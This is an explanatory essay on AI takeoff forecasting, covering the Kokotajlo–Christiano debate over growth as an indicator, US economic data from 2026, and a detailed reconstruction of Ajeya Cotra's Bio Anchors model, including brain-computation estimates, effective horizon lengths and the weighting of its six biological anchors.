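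Kokotajlo's forecast depended on the definition of "fast takeoff". In a discussion of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, he gave a 70% chance to a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense and about 85% to one in Christiano's sense.

Christiano was not persuaded either, and told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought AI would speed up product development so much that companies could deploy each generation of AI before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not significantly change his view. They disagree about how long adoption takes compared with the time between generations of AI, which economists could at least try to measure.

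### What to watch instead

Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by conditions in the period before the first major potential point of no return. He calls it slower the more of these conditions hold:

- Smaller failures have given people a chance to learn before any catastrophic one.
- The important AI systems differ from each other, so they aren't all versions of one model.
- Many more people are seriously worried about AI risk.
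- Progress is spread across many projects.
- The world has already become strange, with important changes happening quickly.

These conditions affect how well people could respond to a dangerous AI, which growth measures only indirectly. They are also much harder to score, and Kokotajlo admits that he has no precise test for them. He would still rather start with a rough definition of what matters and sharpen it than adopt a precise definition of something else. That is a sensible way to choose a research subject, but it is less useful for settling a bet, since two people could disagree about whether the world had become strange enough in a given year. He later accepted that the list was incomplete, after readers suggested adding cooperation between the groups involved and how foreseeable events were.

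In response to the objection that major commercial uses of AI should precede the point of no return, he agreed that the market value of leading AI projects is a significantly better guide than GWP. Share prices respond to the profits investors expect, so they can rise years before output does. But they can also rise because investors are wrong, and they would give little warning of a danger investors had not noticed.

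Another option is to measure AI's abilities directly. Davidson's 2023 report, as described in Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, measures takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson forecasts that this will take about three years. This measure doesn't require waiting for firms to adopt the technology, but someone still has to decide which jobs AI can do.

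### Growth and AI in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to a rise of about 1.1% over the quarter, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). This is fast for the United States but far below the 19% a year needed for output to double in four years. Axios attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the construction of AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI it runs never does anything useful.

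Productivity is a better indicator of AI doing people's work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% from a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range for the past two years. Meanwhile, the length of software tasks that public models can complete with a 50% success rate, as measured by METR, rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

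This pattern fits Kokotajlo's view that economic growth lags behind AI ability. A commenter on his post cited research on steam engines, electric dynamos and computers, which found that such technologies can lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around them. But the pattern also fits the simpler explanation that software tasks are a small part of the economy and unusually easy to automate.

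Growth figures alone don't show how near the point of no return is. Drawing a conclusion from them also requires a view on whether growth would speed up before that point. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that the point of no return is near, and a 95% chance of normal growth now if it is far off. One agrees with Christiano and thinks the chance of normal growth would be only 20% if the point were near. After seeing normal growth, this person should lower the 50% to about 17%. The other agrees with Kokotajlo, puts that chance at 70%, and should lower the 50% only to about 42%.

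Normal growth makes it harder to expect both a slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, and very powerful AI soon. For example, if world output doubles during 2031, a slow takeoff requires an earlier doubling over four years, starting no later than January 2027.

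## From the human brain to the size of a model

Growth figures show what AI has already done to the economy. Cotra worked from the other end and estimated when someone could first afford to train AI capable of transforming it. Her model comes down to one inequality. A project can afford to train a transformative model in year *Y* if

*R* / *A*(*Y*) ≤ *S*(*Y*) × *F*(*Y*)

The left side is the computation that the training would take in year *Y*, and the right side is the computation that the project could buy. The four inputs are:

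- *R*, the 2020 training requirement, which is the number of FLOP needed with the algorithms and architectures of 2020
- *A*(*Y*), algorithmic progress, or how many times less computation the same result takes with the algorithms of year *Y*
- *S*(*Y*), the most that any project would spend on the training run, in dollars
- *F*(*Y*), the number of FLOP that a dollar buys

Suppose *R* is 10^34 FLOP and algorithms have become 100 times as efficient, so training now takes 10^32 FLOP. A project willing to spend $100 billion (10^11 dollars) could afford this if a dollar bought 10^21 FLOP. If a dollar bought only 10^20 FLOP, the project could buy only a tenth of the computation it needed.

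Nobody knows *R*, so Cotra gives it a probability distribution. She uses a single best guess per year for each of the other inputs. The probability that a transformative model is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution for *R* at or below *A* × *S* × *F*. As algorithms and chips improve and budgets grow, that product increases, and so does the probability.

Most of the report is about *R*, because it accounts for most of the uncertainty. Cotra told Filan that her distribution for it spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Of the four inputs, she spent the least time on algorithmic progress, as she admits in a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

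### One model as a stand-in for transformative AI

Estimating the computation needed to train an AI requires a specific program to train, and "AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast" does not describe one. Cotra therefore uses a proxy, the transformative model, which is a single trained model, similar in form to GPT-3, that would have a transformative effect if people used many copies of it everywhere.

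To estimate how large such a model would be, she imagined a virtual human that could do any work a person can do remotely, about as well, quickly and cheaply. She thought this was slightly more than would be needed to transform the economy. A real transformative model might be far better than people at some things and lack other human abilities, and it could be somewhat less capable overall than the virtual human.

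Her model therefore estimates the year in which somebody could afford a certain training run. TAI could come earlier, for example if several specialised models and some hand-written code transformed the economy together. It could also come later, if the money for computation were available but the training data were not. In an illustrated summary of the report, Epoch AI calls the date for a single big model a "soft upper bound" on the date for TAI, because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to achieve it. Cotra expected these considerations outside the model to matter less than the uncertainty within it.

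The growth definition also affects the result less than one might expect. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same biological comparisons under a somewhat different definition of TAI. This seems right, since the key number comes from the human brain, which gives no information about how fast an economy would grow.

### Why computation

Epoch AI lists several reasons for treating computation as the main bottleneck. Researchers proposed many of the algorithms behind modern AI decades earlier, but these became competitive only with much more computation. Scaling laws suggest that models improve predictably as the computation used to train them grows. Computation is also easy to count, whereas data and algorithms have no standard unit.

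Epoch AI adds that training computation had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. This comparison is weaker evidence than the history of old algorithms, because the 44-fold figure comes from image classification, where progress may have been slower than elsewhere. Also, faster growth in one input does not show that it caused more of the improvement.

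Cotra told Filan that data and environments (the settings in which a model practises a task) might limit a project even if its developers could afford the computation and knew how to do the training. A forecaster who expects this can still use the inequality by raising *R* or by making the requirement fall more slowly. They would have to estimate the size of that change from evidence about data, which a comparison with the brain cannot provide.

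### How much computation the brain does

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before Bio Anchors. In the 1990s and 2000s, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated when a computer as powerful as a brain would cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra says that forecasts of this kind tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thinks the forecasters underestimated how hard it is to find the right program once the computer exists.

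In machine learning, developers find the program through training, which takes far more computation than running the program once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Bio Anchors still begins with the brain's speed, but only as a step towards estimating the computation needed for training.

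Cotra takes her estimate of that speed from a study by Joseph Carlsmith, then her colleague at Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating it.

| Method | How it works | What Carlsmith concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Estimate the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform its tasks | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough |
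| Functional | Take a part of the brain whose job AI can roughly do, such as the visual cortex or the retina, and scale up to the whole | Weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low |
| Limit | Combine the brain's energy budget with the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information | The requirement is unlikely to exceed these upper bounds, though the method isn't airtight |
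| Communication | Infer computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain | Possibly useful, but he had not checked the estimates |

The mechanistic estimate is mostly multiplication. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and each fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. In her central estimate, Cotra assumes that each firing is equivalent to 1 to 10 FLOP. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the highest gives 2 × 10^16. Her median is 10^15 FLOP/s, or about one FLOP per second per synapse for a brain with 10^15 synapses. Reaching the top of Carlsmith's range would take about 50 FLOP per firing, even with the highest synapse count and firing rate.

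This arithmetic leaves out whatever happens inside neurons. Cotra defends the omission by pointing out that the brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so the processing inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as the activity at a synapse before it dominated the total. Many people find this too simple for such an impressive and poorly understood organ, and suspect that the brain does a lot of computation that nobody has noticed. According to Cotra, Carlsmith looked at many places where such computation might occur and found most of them not very plausible. She accepted his conclusions but expected other people to disagree.

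Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. He estimates how much computation is enough because the minimum is harder to establish: a clever program might do the same work with less computation than the brain uses. He also warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, that he is a philosopher by training, and that the way he found his experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

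If his central estimate is right, the hardware has been available for some time. In 2020, a V100, a chip widely used for AI, did about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, so ten of them would have matched the brain for about $100,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, would have been 400 times as fast as the brain. Memory and the speed of moving data could still have been obstacles, as Carlsmith notes, but the larger problem was that nobody had the software.

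### From a brain to a neural network

Cotra measures the computation needed to run a model in FLOP per subjective second, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A person reads three or four words a second, so a language model that performs 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as the brain but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second uses as much computation per subjective second as the brain does. Measured in FLOP/s, the same model would appear to need a larger "brain" whenever it was run faster.

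Cotra estimated that a transformative model would need about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. This is one order of magnitude above the brain's 10^15, a difference she calls a "relatively modest constant factor". The two figures may differ because a neural network built with the methods of 2020 might get more or less out of each operation than a brain does. She reached her estimate by weighing several rough comparisons.

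One compares human inventions with their natural counterparts. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, found that human designs tend to be two to three orders of magnitude worse than evolution's in energy use. Cotra gave Filan the example of eyes, which are smaller than cameras, have many more "megapixels" and take less energy to make. When Filan was surprised that an unguided process could outperform intelligent engineers, Cotra replied that evolution has had billions of years, while a small fraction of humanity has spent about a century on cameras.

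The result depends on the measure. Solar panels convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, but they cost far more to make. It is also unclear why a neural network should lag behind a brain by the same factor as a camera lags behind an eye. Engineers can also copy natural designs that they understand.

Cotra also compared AI systems directly with animals. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a bee's brain. She thought it reasonable to call AlphaStar about as sophisticated as a bee, and to call GPT-3, which used more computation, more sophisticated than a bee.

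These comparisons suggest a smaller penalty than Christiano's. If the architectures of 2020 were 100 times worse than nature's, AlphaStar should have resembled an animal with a brain a hundredth the size of a bee's, roughly a fruit fly. But nobody knows how to tell whether a program that plays StarCraft is more like a bee or a fruit fly. GPT-3 is an even weaker test, because it uses so much more computation than a bee that it could be more sophisticated even if its design were much worse. Each of its 10^11 parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every word or part of a word that the model processes. At human reading speed, this comes to about 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. A bee has about 10^9 synapses, so at one operation per synapse per second, GPT-3 uses about 1,000 times as much computation as a bee.

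Finally, a transformative model would need a narrower set of skills than a brain. Evolution shaped people to find food, avoid predators and raise children, none of which a virtual assistant has to do. Cotra guessed that this lowers the requirement by about one order of magnitude.

In the interview with Filan, she combined these considerations in round numbers. Human designs are a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's, which raises the figure from 10^15 to 10^17, and the narrower skills bring it back down to 10^16. By the estimate above, such a model would take about 10,000 times as much computation to run as GPT-3.

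Because the adjustment is largely intuition, Cotra also added about two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation of her distribution. A standard deviation of two orders of magnitude alone would leave about a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside the range from 10^14 to 10^18. An error in the estimated computation for running a model also leads to a larger error in the estimate for training it, because larger models need more training data as well as more computation for each piece of data.

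### Would the answer have been different in 1980?

The training requirement in the inequality applies to 2020. If algorithms improve over time, the requirement for an earlier year should be higher. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result halves every two or three years. At one halving every two and a half years, training a transformative model should take about 250 times as much computation with the algorithms of 2000 as with those of 2020, and about 65,000 times as much with the algorithms of 1980.

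The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2020 that the brain estimate alone could not reflect this. The brain does the same amount of computation every year, so a forecaster in 1980 who assumed that a model would need 10^15 FLOP/s would have got the same answer as one in 2020, even though algorithms had improved in between. Shah thought that comparing human designs with nature's avoided the problem, because human designs would presumably have compared less well in the past. Cotra likewise told Filan that human designs are getting better, which should shrink the penalty over time.

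David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's blog, argued in 2026 that the comparisons don't work this way. He listed some of Cotra's reference points, including dialysis machines and kidneys, solar panels and leaves, and the energy efficiency of a V100 chip. Most of them, he wrote, had little to do with the state of machine-learning algorithms in 2020 and would have given nearly the same estimate twenty years earlier or later. Alexander repeated the point in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it.

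This seems correct as a criticism of those reference points. A dialysis machine from 2000 was not hundreds of times worse than one from 2020, and even if it had been, that would not be evidence about neural networks. Chips did improve enormously over those years, but their efficiency is the wrong measure. The brain does an estimated 10^15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts, while a V100 needs about 300 watts for 10^14 FLOP/s, so the brain is about 150 times as efficient. That is a difference in hardware, which the inequality already includes in the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Better hardware does not change how many FLOP a good algorithm needs.

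The bee comparison is a better defence of Cotra's estimate, because it does depend on the year. An ordinary desktop computer in 2000 could do roughly 10^9 FLOP/s, about as much as a bee's brain by the synapse arithmetic, but nobody then had a program for it that could play a game as complicated as StarCraft the way AlphaStar did. A forecaster who compared programs with animals in 2000 would have concluded that algorithms were much further behind nature and added a larger penalty. The data part of the training requirement also reflects its date, because Cotra estimated it from scaling laws fitted to recent neural networks.

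This reply ties the estimate only loosely to 2020. Cotra compared models with animals to check for very large errors. She reasoned that if the true training requirement were ten orders of magnitude above her estimate, the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near the abilities of even a fruit fly, and if it were ten orders of magnitude below, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. Neither was the case, so an error of that size is unlikely. But a test that can rule out a ten-billion-fold error may easily miss a hundredfold one. At one halving every two and a half years, a hundredfold error in the training requirement equals about 17 years of algorithmic progress. The forecast date would move by less than that, because budgets grow and chips improve at the same time.

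## How much computation training would take

Cotra's median estimate is that a transformative model would do about 10^16 FLOP for each subjective second it ran. Training would take a very large but unknown number of subjective seconds, so Cotra estimated the total training computation in six ways, which she calls biological anchors. Their medians range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, so the combined estimate depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets.

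Four of the anchors use the same formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

- *F* is the computation it takes to run the model, in FLOP per subjective second. (In the inequality about what a project can afford, *F* stood for FLOP per dollar.)
- *H* is the effective horizon length, which is how many subjective seconds of experience the model needs for one useful piece of feedback, or data point.
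- *P* is the number of parameters.
- *K* and α are constants that turn the number of parameters into the number of data points the model needs, *K* × *P*^α.

Multiplying the number of data points by the seconds in each gives the length of training in subjective seconds. Multiplying that by *F* gives the total FLOP.

### Parameters and data points

A typical neural network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, the processing of one input. Cotra expected a transformative model to need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes a second to work at human speed. Her evidence is that synapses fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, that people read about four words a second, and that human reactions take a tenth to a quarter of a second.

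Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second for each parameter, so a model that does 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra chose a ratio of about 30, which makes *P* about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. She went above 10, the middle of her range on a logarithmic scale, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data, so developers would try to do more computation with each parameter.

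The number of data points comes from a scaling law. Machine-learning theory suggests that data should grow roughly in proportion to parameters, which would make the exponent α equal to 1. Cotra used a median of 0.8, based largely on a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues about language models. With that exponent, ten times as many parameters need about 6.3 times as much data, and 3 × 10^14 parameters need about 10^13 data points if *K* is about 26. If the brain estimate *F* is ten times too low, *P* will be too, and the training requirement will be about 63 times too low, because the error affects it both directly and through the amount of data.

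Multiplying 10^16, 10^13 and *H* gives *H* × 10^29 FLOP. Cotra's results are closer to *H* × 10^30, probably because she multiplied whole probability distributions, and the median of a product often differs from the product of the medians. Suppose two independent quantities each have a two-thirds chance of being 1 and a one-third chance of being 100. Both medians are 1, but the chance that both equal 1 is only 4/9, so the median of their product is 100. The tenfold gap matters little because Cotra thinks *H* could be anything from one second to several years.

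### What counts as a data point

Cotra formally defines the effective horizon length as the average amount of data it takes to judge, to a chosen degree of certainty, whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. It differs from METR's time horizon, which describes models that are already trained. The AI Futures Project writes in *Beyond the Last Horizon* that Cotra's report is the earliest discussion of AI horizons it knows of.

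In her interview with AXRP, Cotra gave examples across the range. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting each word, so its horizon is about a second. A program that learns StarCraft only from wins and losses gets one data point from a ten-minute game. A student who spends an hour on a hard maths problem and then looks up the answer gets one data point an hour. An animal might live for years before it reproduces or fails to, and its whole life gives evolution a single data point.

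The same model could therefore need very different amounts of training computation, depending on how long each data point lasts. At *H* × 10^30 FLOP, training on one-second data points would take 10^30 FLOP. If each data point lasted a subjective year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, training on the same number of data points would take 3 × 10^37 FLOP.

A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If a program classifies photographs and a coin toss decides whether it gets feedback on each one, it needs more photographs but can process them all at once. Feedback on making coffee is reliable, but each step depends on the one before, so nobody can judge an attempt until the coffee is in the cup. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as the ones behind the scaling laws, but not that horizons would stay the same, because they were already growing. Programs that played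 Atari games in 2015 took account of about the next seven seconds, while those that played StarCraft and Dota 2 in 2020 looked five to ten minutes ahead.

Long horizons could also make training slow, even for a project that could pay for it. Cotra told Filan that developers can usually process most of the data in parallel. With 100 million data points, for example, they might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 sequential steps. But if each data point lasted a subjective year, those steps would take 1,000 years at human speed. The model would have to run about a thousand times faster than a person to finish within a year, and people could then supply only a tiny share of its feedback.

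Nobody had studied effective horizon length directly when Cotra wrote. She suggested training a model on many levels of a puzzle game that take a skilled person about an hour each and give no score until the end. If training took much less computation than an hour-long horizon implied, she would give more weight to short horizons. A later research summary, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, doubts that *H* can be used in practice to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative model. Horizons are hard to measure accurately, and techniques such as curriculum learning, in which a model practises easy tasks before hard ones, can reduce the computation needed. The summary calls the evidence for this conclusion weak, but the conclusion concerns the input that Cotra found most uncertain.

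### The case for a long horizon

The usual way to train a neural network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Models trained this way need far more experience than a person does. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a human professional trains for a few years. GPT-3's training was equivalent to about 3,000 years of reading, and it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language.

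Cotra argued that a model able to transform the economy on its own would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, because it would have to either learn many different jobs or do research too fast for human scientists to keep teaching it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use, so she doubted that researchers could design a much better learning method by hand. She thought they would more likely get one through meta-learning, in which SGD trains a model that develops its own way of learning.

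Finding out which of two models is better at learning complicated skills requires watching both of them learn some, which could take months. Natural selection probably worked in a similar way to improve animals' ability to learn, over generations that typically lasted months or years. Cotra therefore treats a horizon of months or years as the "naive" default.

This would also explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. Cotra estimated that training a model to master unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million, assuming that each data point is an hour of play and that the model is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. That is a lot to spend on a model with little commercial value.

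### Ways to shorten it

Developers might not have to wait for the long-term results of everything a model does. People could reward it for actions that they expect to turn out well, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth long before the benefit is visible. Developers could also train a model to imitate experts, or to carry out short steps of reasoning and combine them into long plans. Some skills learned on short problems may extend to longer ones without extra training, much as a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any it has seen.

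Long-term behaviour may also be simpler than short-term behaviour. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game lasts about twenty. Its fast, precise fighting made up for mediocre strategy, so it didn't need much experience of how whole games unfold. Some valuable work also comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist, for example, spends days or weeks deciding whether to invest in one company and then moves on to the next.

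Cotra thought that even models with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, including customer service, routine programming and repetitive factory work, but it was an open question whether they could transform the economy. She expected the techniques for shortening horizons to improve with practice, which would make a horizon of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her model leaves out this improvement and keeps the probabilities of different horizons the same in every year.

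### Averaging long and short horizons

A transformative model would probably learn some things from one-second data points and others from much longer ones, so *H* has to be an average. Cotra had heard three views about what the average would be.

On one view, a model that learns to predict text, video and other data builds up concepts that it can apply to long tasks after a little extra training. Nearly all of the training would then be prediction, so *H* would stay close to the horizon for prediction.

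Others expect perhaps 1% or 10% of the data to consist of long tasks, especially learning difficult skills over months or years. Even a small share of long tasks would dominate the average length of a data point. If 1% of the data points last a subjective year and the rest last a second, the average is about 3.7 days.

Another possibility is that longer data points become steadily rarer. Suppose 80% of data points last one second, 80% of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, or 32 years. The average is then about 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead of 80%, the average rises to 4.4 years. Even in the 15-minute case, more than half of the average comes from the one data point in two million that lasts 32 years, so a forecaster could be right about nearly all the data points and still be badly wrong about how much computation training would take.

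When she began the project, Cotra leaned towards the view that long tasks would dominate, but by the end she was very unsure. She found that different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among people she had talked to. She divided the possible horizons into three bands and used each as a separate anchor. Within each band, she treated every tenfold range of *H* as equally likely.

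| Band | Range of *H* (subjective time) | Median *H* | Median training requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP |

The report gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band. This must be an error, because a band with a median of one year and a width of three orders of magnitude starts at 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. The printed medians are rough too. Each band's horizons are a thousand times longer than the previous band's, so the median training requirements should be about 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37. Epoch AI rounds the outer two differently, to 10^32 and 10^37.

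### The genome anchor

The other anchors rely on different biological quantities. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, far less than it would take to describe every synapse in a brain. Evolution produced compact genomes that grow into large brains, and perhaps researchers could search for something similarly compact.

The genome anchor keeps *F* at 10^16 but sets *P* to 7.5 × 10^8, one parameter for each byte of the genome. Cotra assumed a horizon of 1 to 32 years, averaging about five, because training would search for abilities that evolution selected over generations. With the values of *K* and α used above, the model would need about 3 × 10^8 data points, for a total of about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra's full distribution is again centred higher, at about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

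Taken literally, the genome anchor requires an unfamiliar kind of model that performs more than ten million FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Such models would save a great deal of computation, so researchers would probably be using them already if they were easy to build. Cotra found another reading more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary neural network and the genome indicates how much of its training has to have a long horizon.

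She was still sceptical that the size of the genome determines the cost of meta-learning. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's. If genome size did determine the cost, a model that learns new video games in an hour should have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020, compared with $200 million by the ordinary scaling law. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this well, but none had succeeded.

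### The lifetime anchor

A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby to a highly productive adult. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does 10^24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times as much as AlphaStar's training took. The lifetime anchor assumes that training a transformative model would take as much computation as the brain does in those 32 years, give or take a modest factor.

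Cotra raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP, and called the exact adjustment somewhat arbitrary. Her main reason was that AI systems needed far more experience than a lifetime provides. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of 32 years, OpenAI's Dota 2 program on about 200 and AlphaStar on more than 10,000. Babies may also be born with a rough understanding of faces, objects and language that researchers would have to build or train into a model. She also thought that a lifetime of learning is more like the energy used to manufacture an object than the energy used to run it. In Christiano's comparisons, human products were about three to five orders of magnitude worse than nature's in manufacturing, a larger gap than in operation.

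The argument for this anchor is that people learn this quickly, so it must be possible. Some of its supporters told Cotra that a model given the right lessons in the right order would learn the basics fast and then find its own, more efficient way to learn. She wasn't convinced. With ordinary amounts of data, the anchor works only if the model is thousands of times smaller than she expected and learns from data points that each last a few seconds. For a model of the size she expected, researchers would need to improve data efficiency hugely within a few years.

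Filan compared the choice between the lifetime and evolution anchors with the debate in psychology over whether people are born as blank slates. Cotra thought the questions were related, but that even if people are born as blank slates, AI would not necessarily take little computation to develop. People might learn nearly everything they know using an excellent learning method that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and researchers would still have to find it.

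### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by the brains of all animals since the first neurons. It assumes that researchers are no more efficient at producing intelligence than natural selection was.

Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. She estimates the computation going on at any one time from nematodes, tiny worms with a population of about 10^21. If each does 10^4 FLOP/s, together they do 10^25 FLOP/s. For comparison, all the human brains alive today do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, but there were far fewer people for most of history. Over 10^16 seconds, the nematode figure gives a total of 10^41 FLOP.

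There are good reasons to think researchers could search more efficiently than evolution did. Animal populations depend on the available food and space, and are probably much larger than an efficient search would need. Whether an animal reproduces is also a noisy test of intelligence, since clever animals often die young through bad luck. AlphaStar is further evidence. Its training used less computation than the world's nematodes perform in a second, but it could do far more than the tiny, jellyfish-like creatures that had the first neurons.

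Cotra nonetheless left the median at 10^41. Her estimate may omit some of evolution's work, such as what happened before true neurons evolved, and she thought some researchers would argue for a higher figure. Lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed wrong because this hypothesis assumes researchers' methods are less efficient. But she gave substantial probability to smaller amounts. She spent the least time on this anchor, and 10^41 is best read as a rough ceiling on what training would take.

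### Amounts that companies could already afford

Some of these distributions included amounts of computation that companies could easily have bought in 2020. Training AlphaStar, for example, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if this much computation were enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have built one, or at least something with a massive economic impact. She calls this the "efficient markets" argument, after the theory that obvious profits in a market rarely go unclaimed.

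Cotra removed all the probability below 10^23 FLOP and none above 10^27. Between those points, the share she kept rose steadily, from a quarter at 10^24 to half at 10^25 and three quarters at 10^26. She then scaled each distribution back up to 100%. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, and its median rose from 10^27 to 10^28. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5%.

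An anchor that loses a lot of probability in this way should also get less weight. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and something that has turned out to be false had a 30% chance under the first and no chance under the second. Their odds are now 70 to 100, so the probability of the first falls from 50% to about 41%. Cotra took this into account when she set the weights.

Some people who expected TAI within about five years told her that she trusted markets too much and was ruling out their view in advance. In the AXRP interview, she conceded that she was doing this to some extent. She found it hard to believe that a transformative model could cost $1 million to train without anyone having done so, but she inferred nothing from the absence of a model that would cost $30 billion.

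The objection has some force, because the argument holds only if companies knew what to train or would have found out by trying. Cotra's training requirement allows researchers two to five years to work out how to use the algorithms of 2020. A company that hadn't yet done so might not have tried a $100 million training run that would have been very profitable. The argument is strongest at the lowest amounts, where many groups had already run large experiments and where Cotra applied it most strictly.

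### Weighting the anchors

Cotra weighted each anchor by how likely it was to describe the smallest amount of computation that would be enough. She started with the largest, the evolution anchor, and thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough. She could imagine someone defending 75%, but not 50% or less. She gave about an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would be enough, though she could see how someone might go as low as a third.

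| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median training requirement | Weight | This anchor or a cheaper one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized model, with data points of seconds to minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome, with data points of years | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% | 35% |
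| Medium horizon | A brain-sized model, with data points of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized model, with data points of weeks to years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% | – |

Epoch AI's summary has the weights for short and long horizons the other way round, at 15% and 20%.

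Cotra gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight as a compromise. Her default was a horizon of months or years, and she thought it quite likely that the techniques for shortening horizons would reduce this by two or three orders of magnitude. Reaching seconds or minutes would require a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude. She still gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20% because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation.

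The long-horizon anchor makes mostly standard assumptions and allows for no shortcuts, so Cotra considered it slightly conservative. Its estimate would be too low if SGD could not find a transformative model at all, or if a model had to be far larger than a brain. She saw no strong reason to be confident of either. SGD had already produced models with many useful abilities, and their failure to learn new skills quickly might just mean they were too small.

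With these weights, the overall median is near that of the medium-horizon anchor. The three anchors that require less computation have 35% of the probability, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. The median would be exactly 3 × 10^34 FLOP if the distributions did not overlap, but they overlap a great deal, so this is only a rough guide.

Cotra told AXRP that the weights were the most subjective part of the work and had drawn most of the criticism. Critics thought that the lifetime anchor's computation would be enough, or that nothing less than the evolution anchor's would be, but they rarely disputed an anchor's median. As a check, she tried weighting all six anchors equally, and then weighting only the three horizon bands equally. The chance of a transformative model within 30 years changed little. But weighting all six equally gave quite a different chance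 for the next five or ten years, because it raised the lifetime anchor's share. This sensitivity is a problem because Open Philanthropy commissioned the report mainly to learn about the near term.

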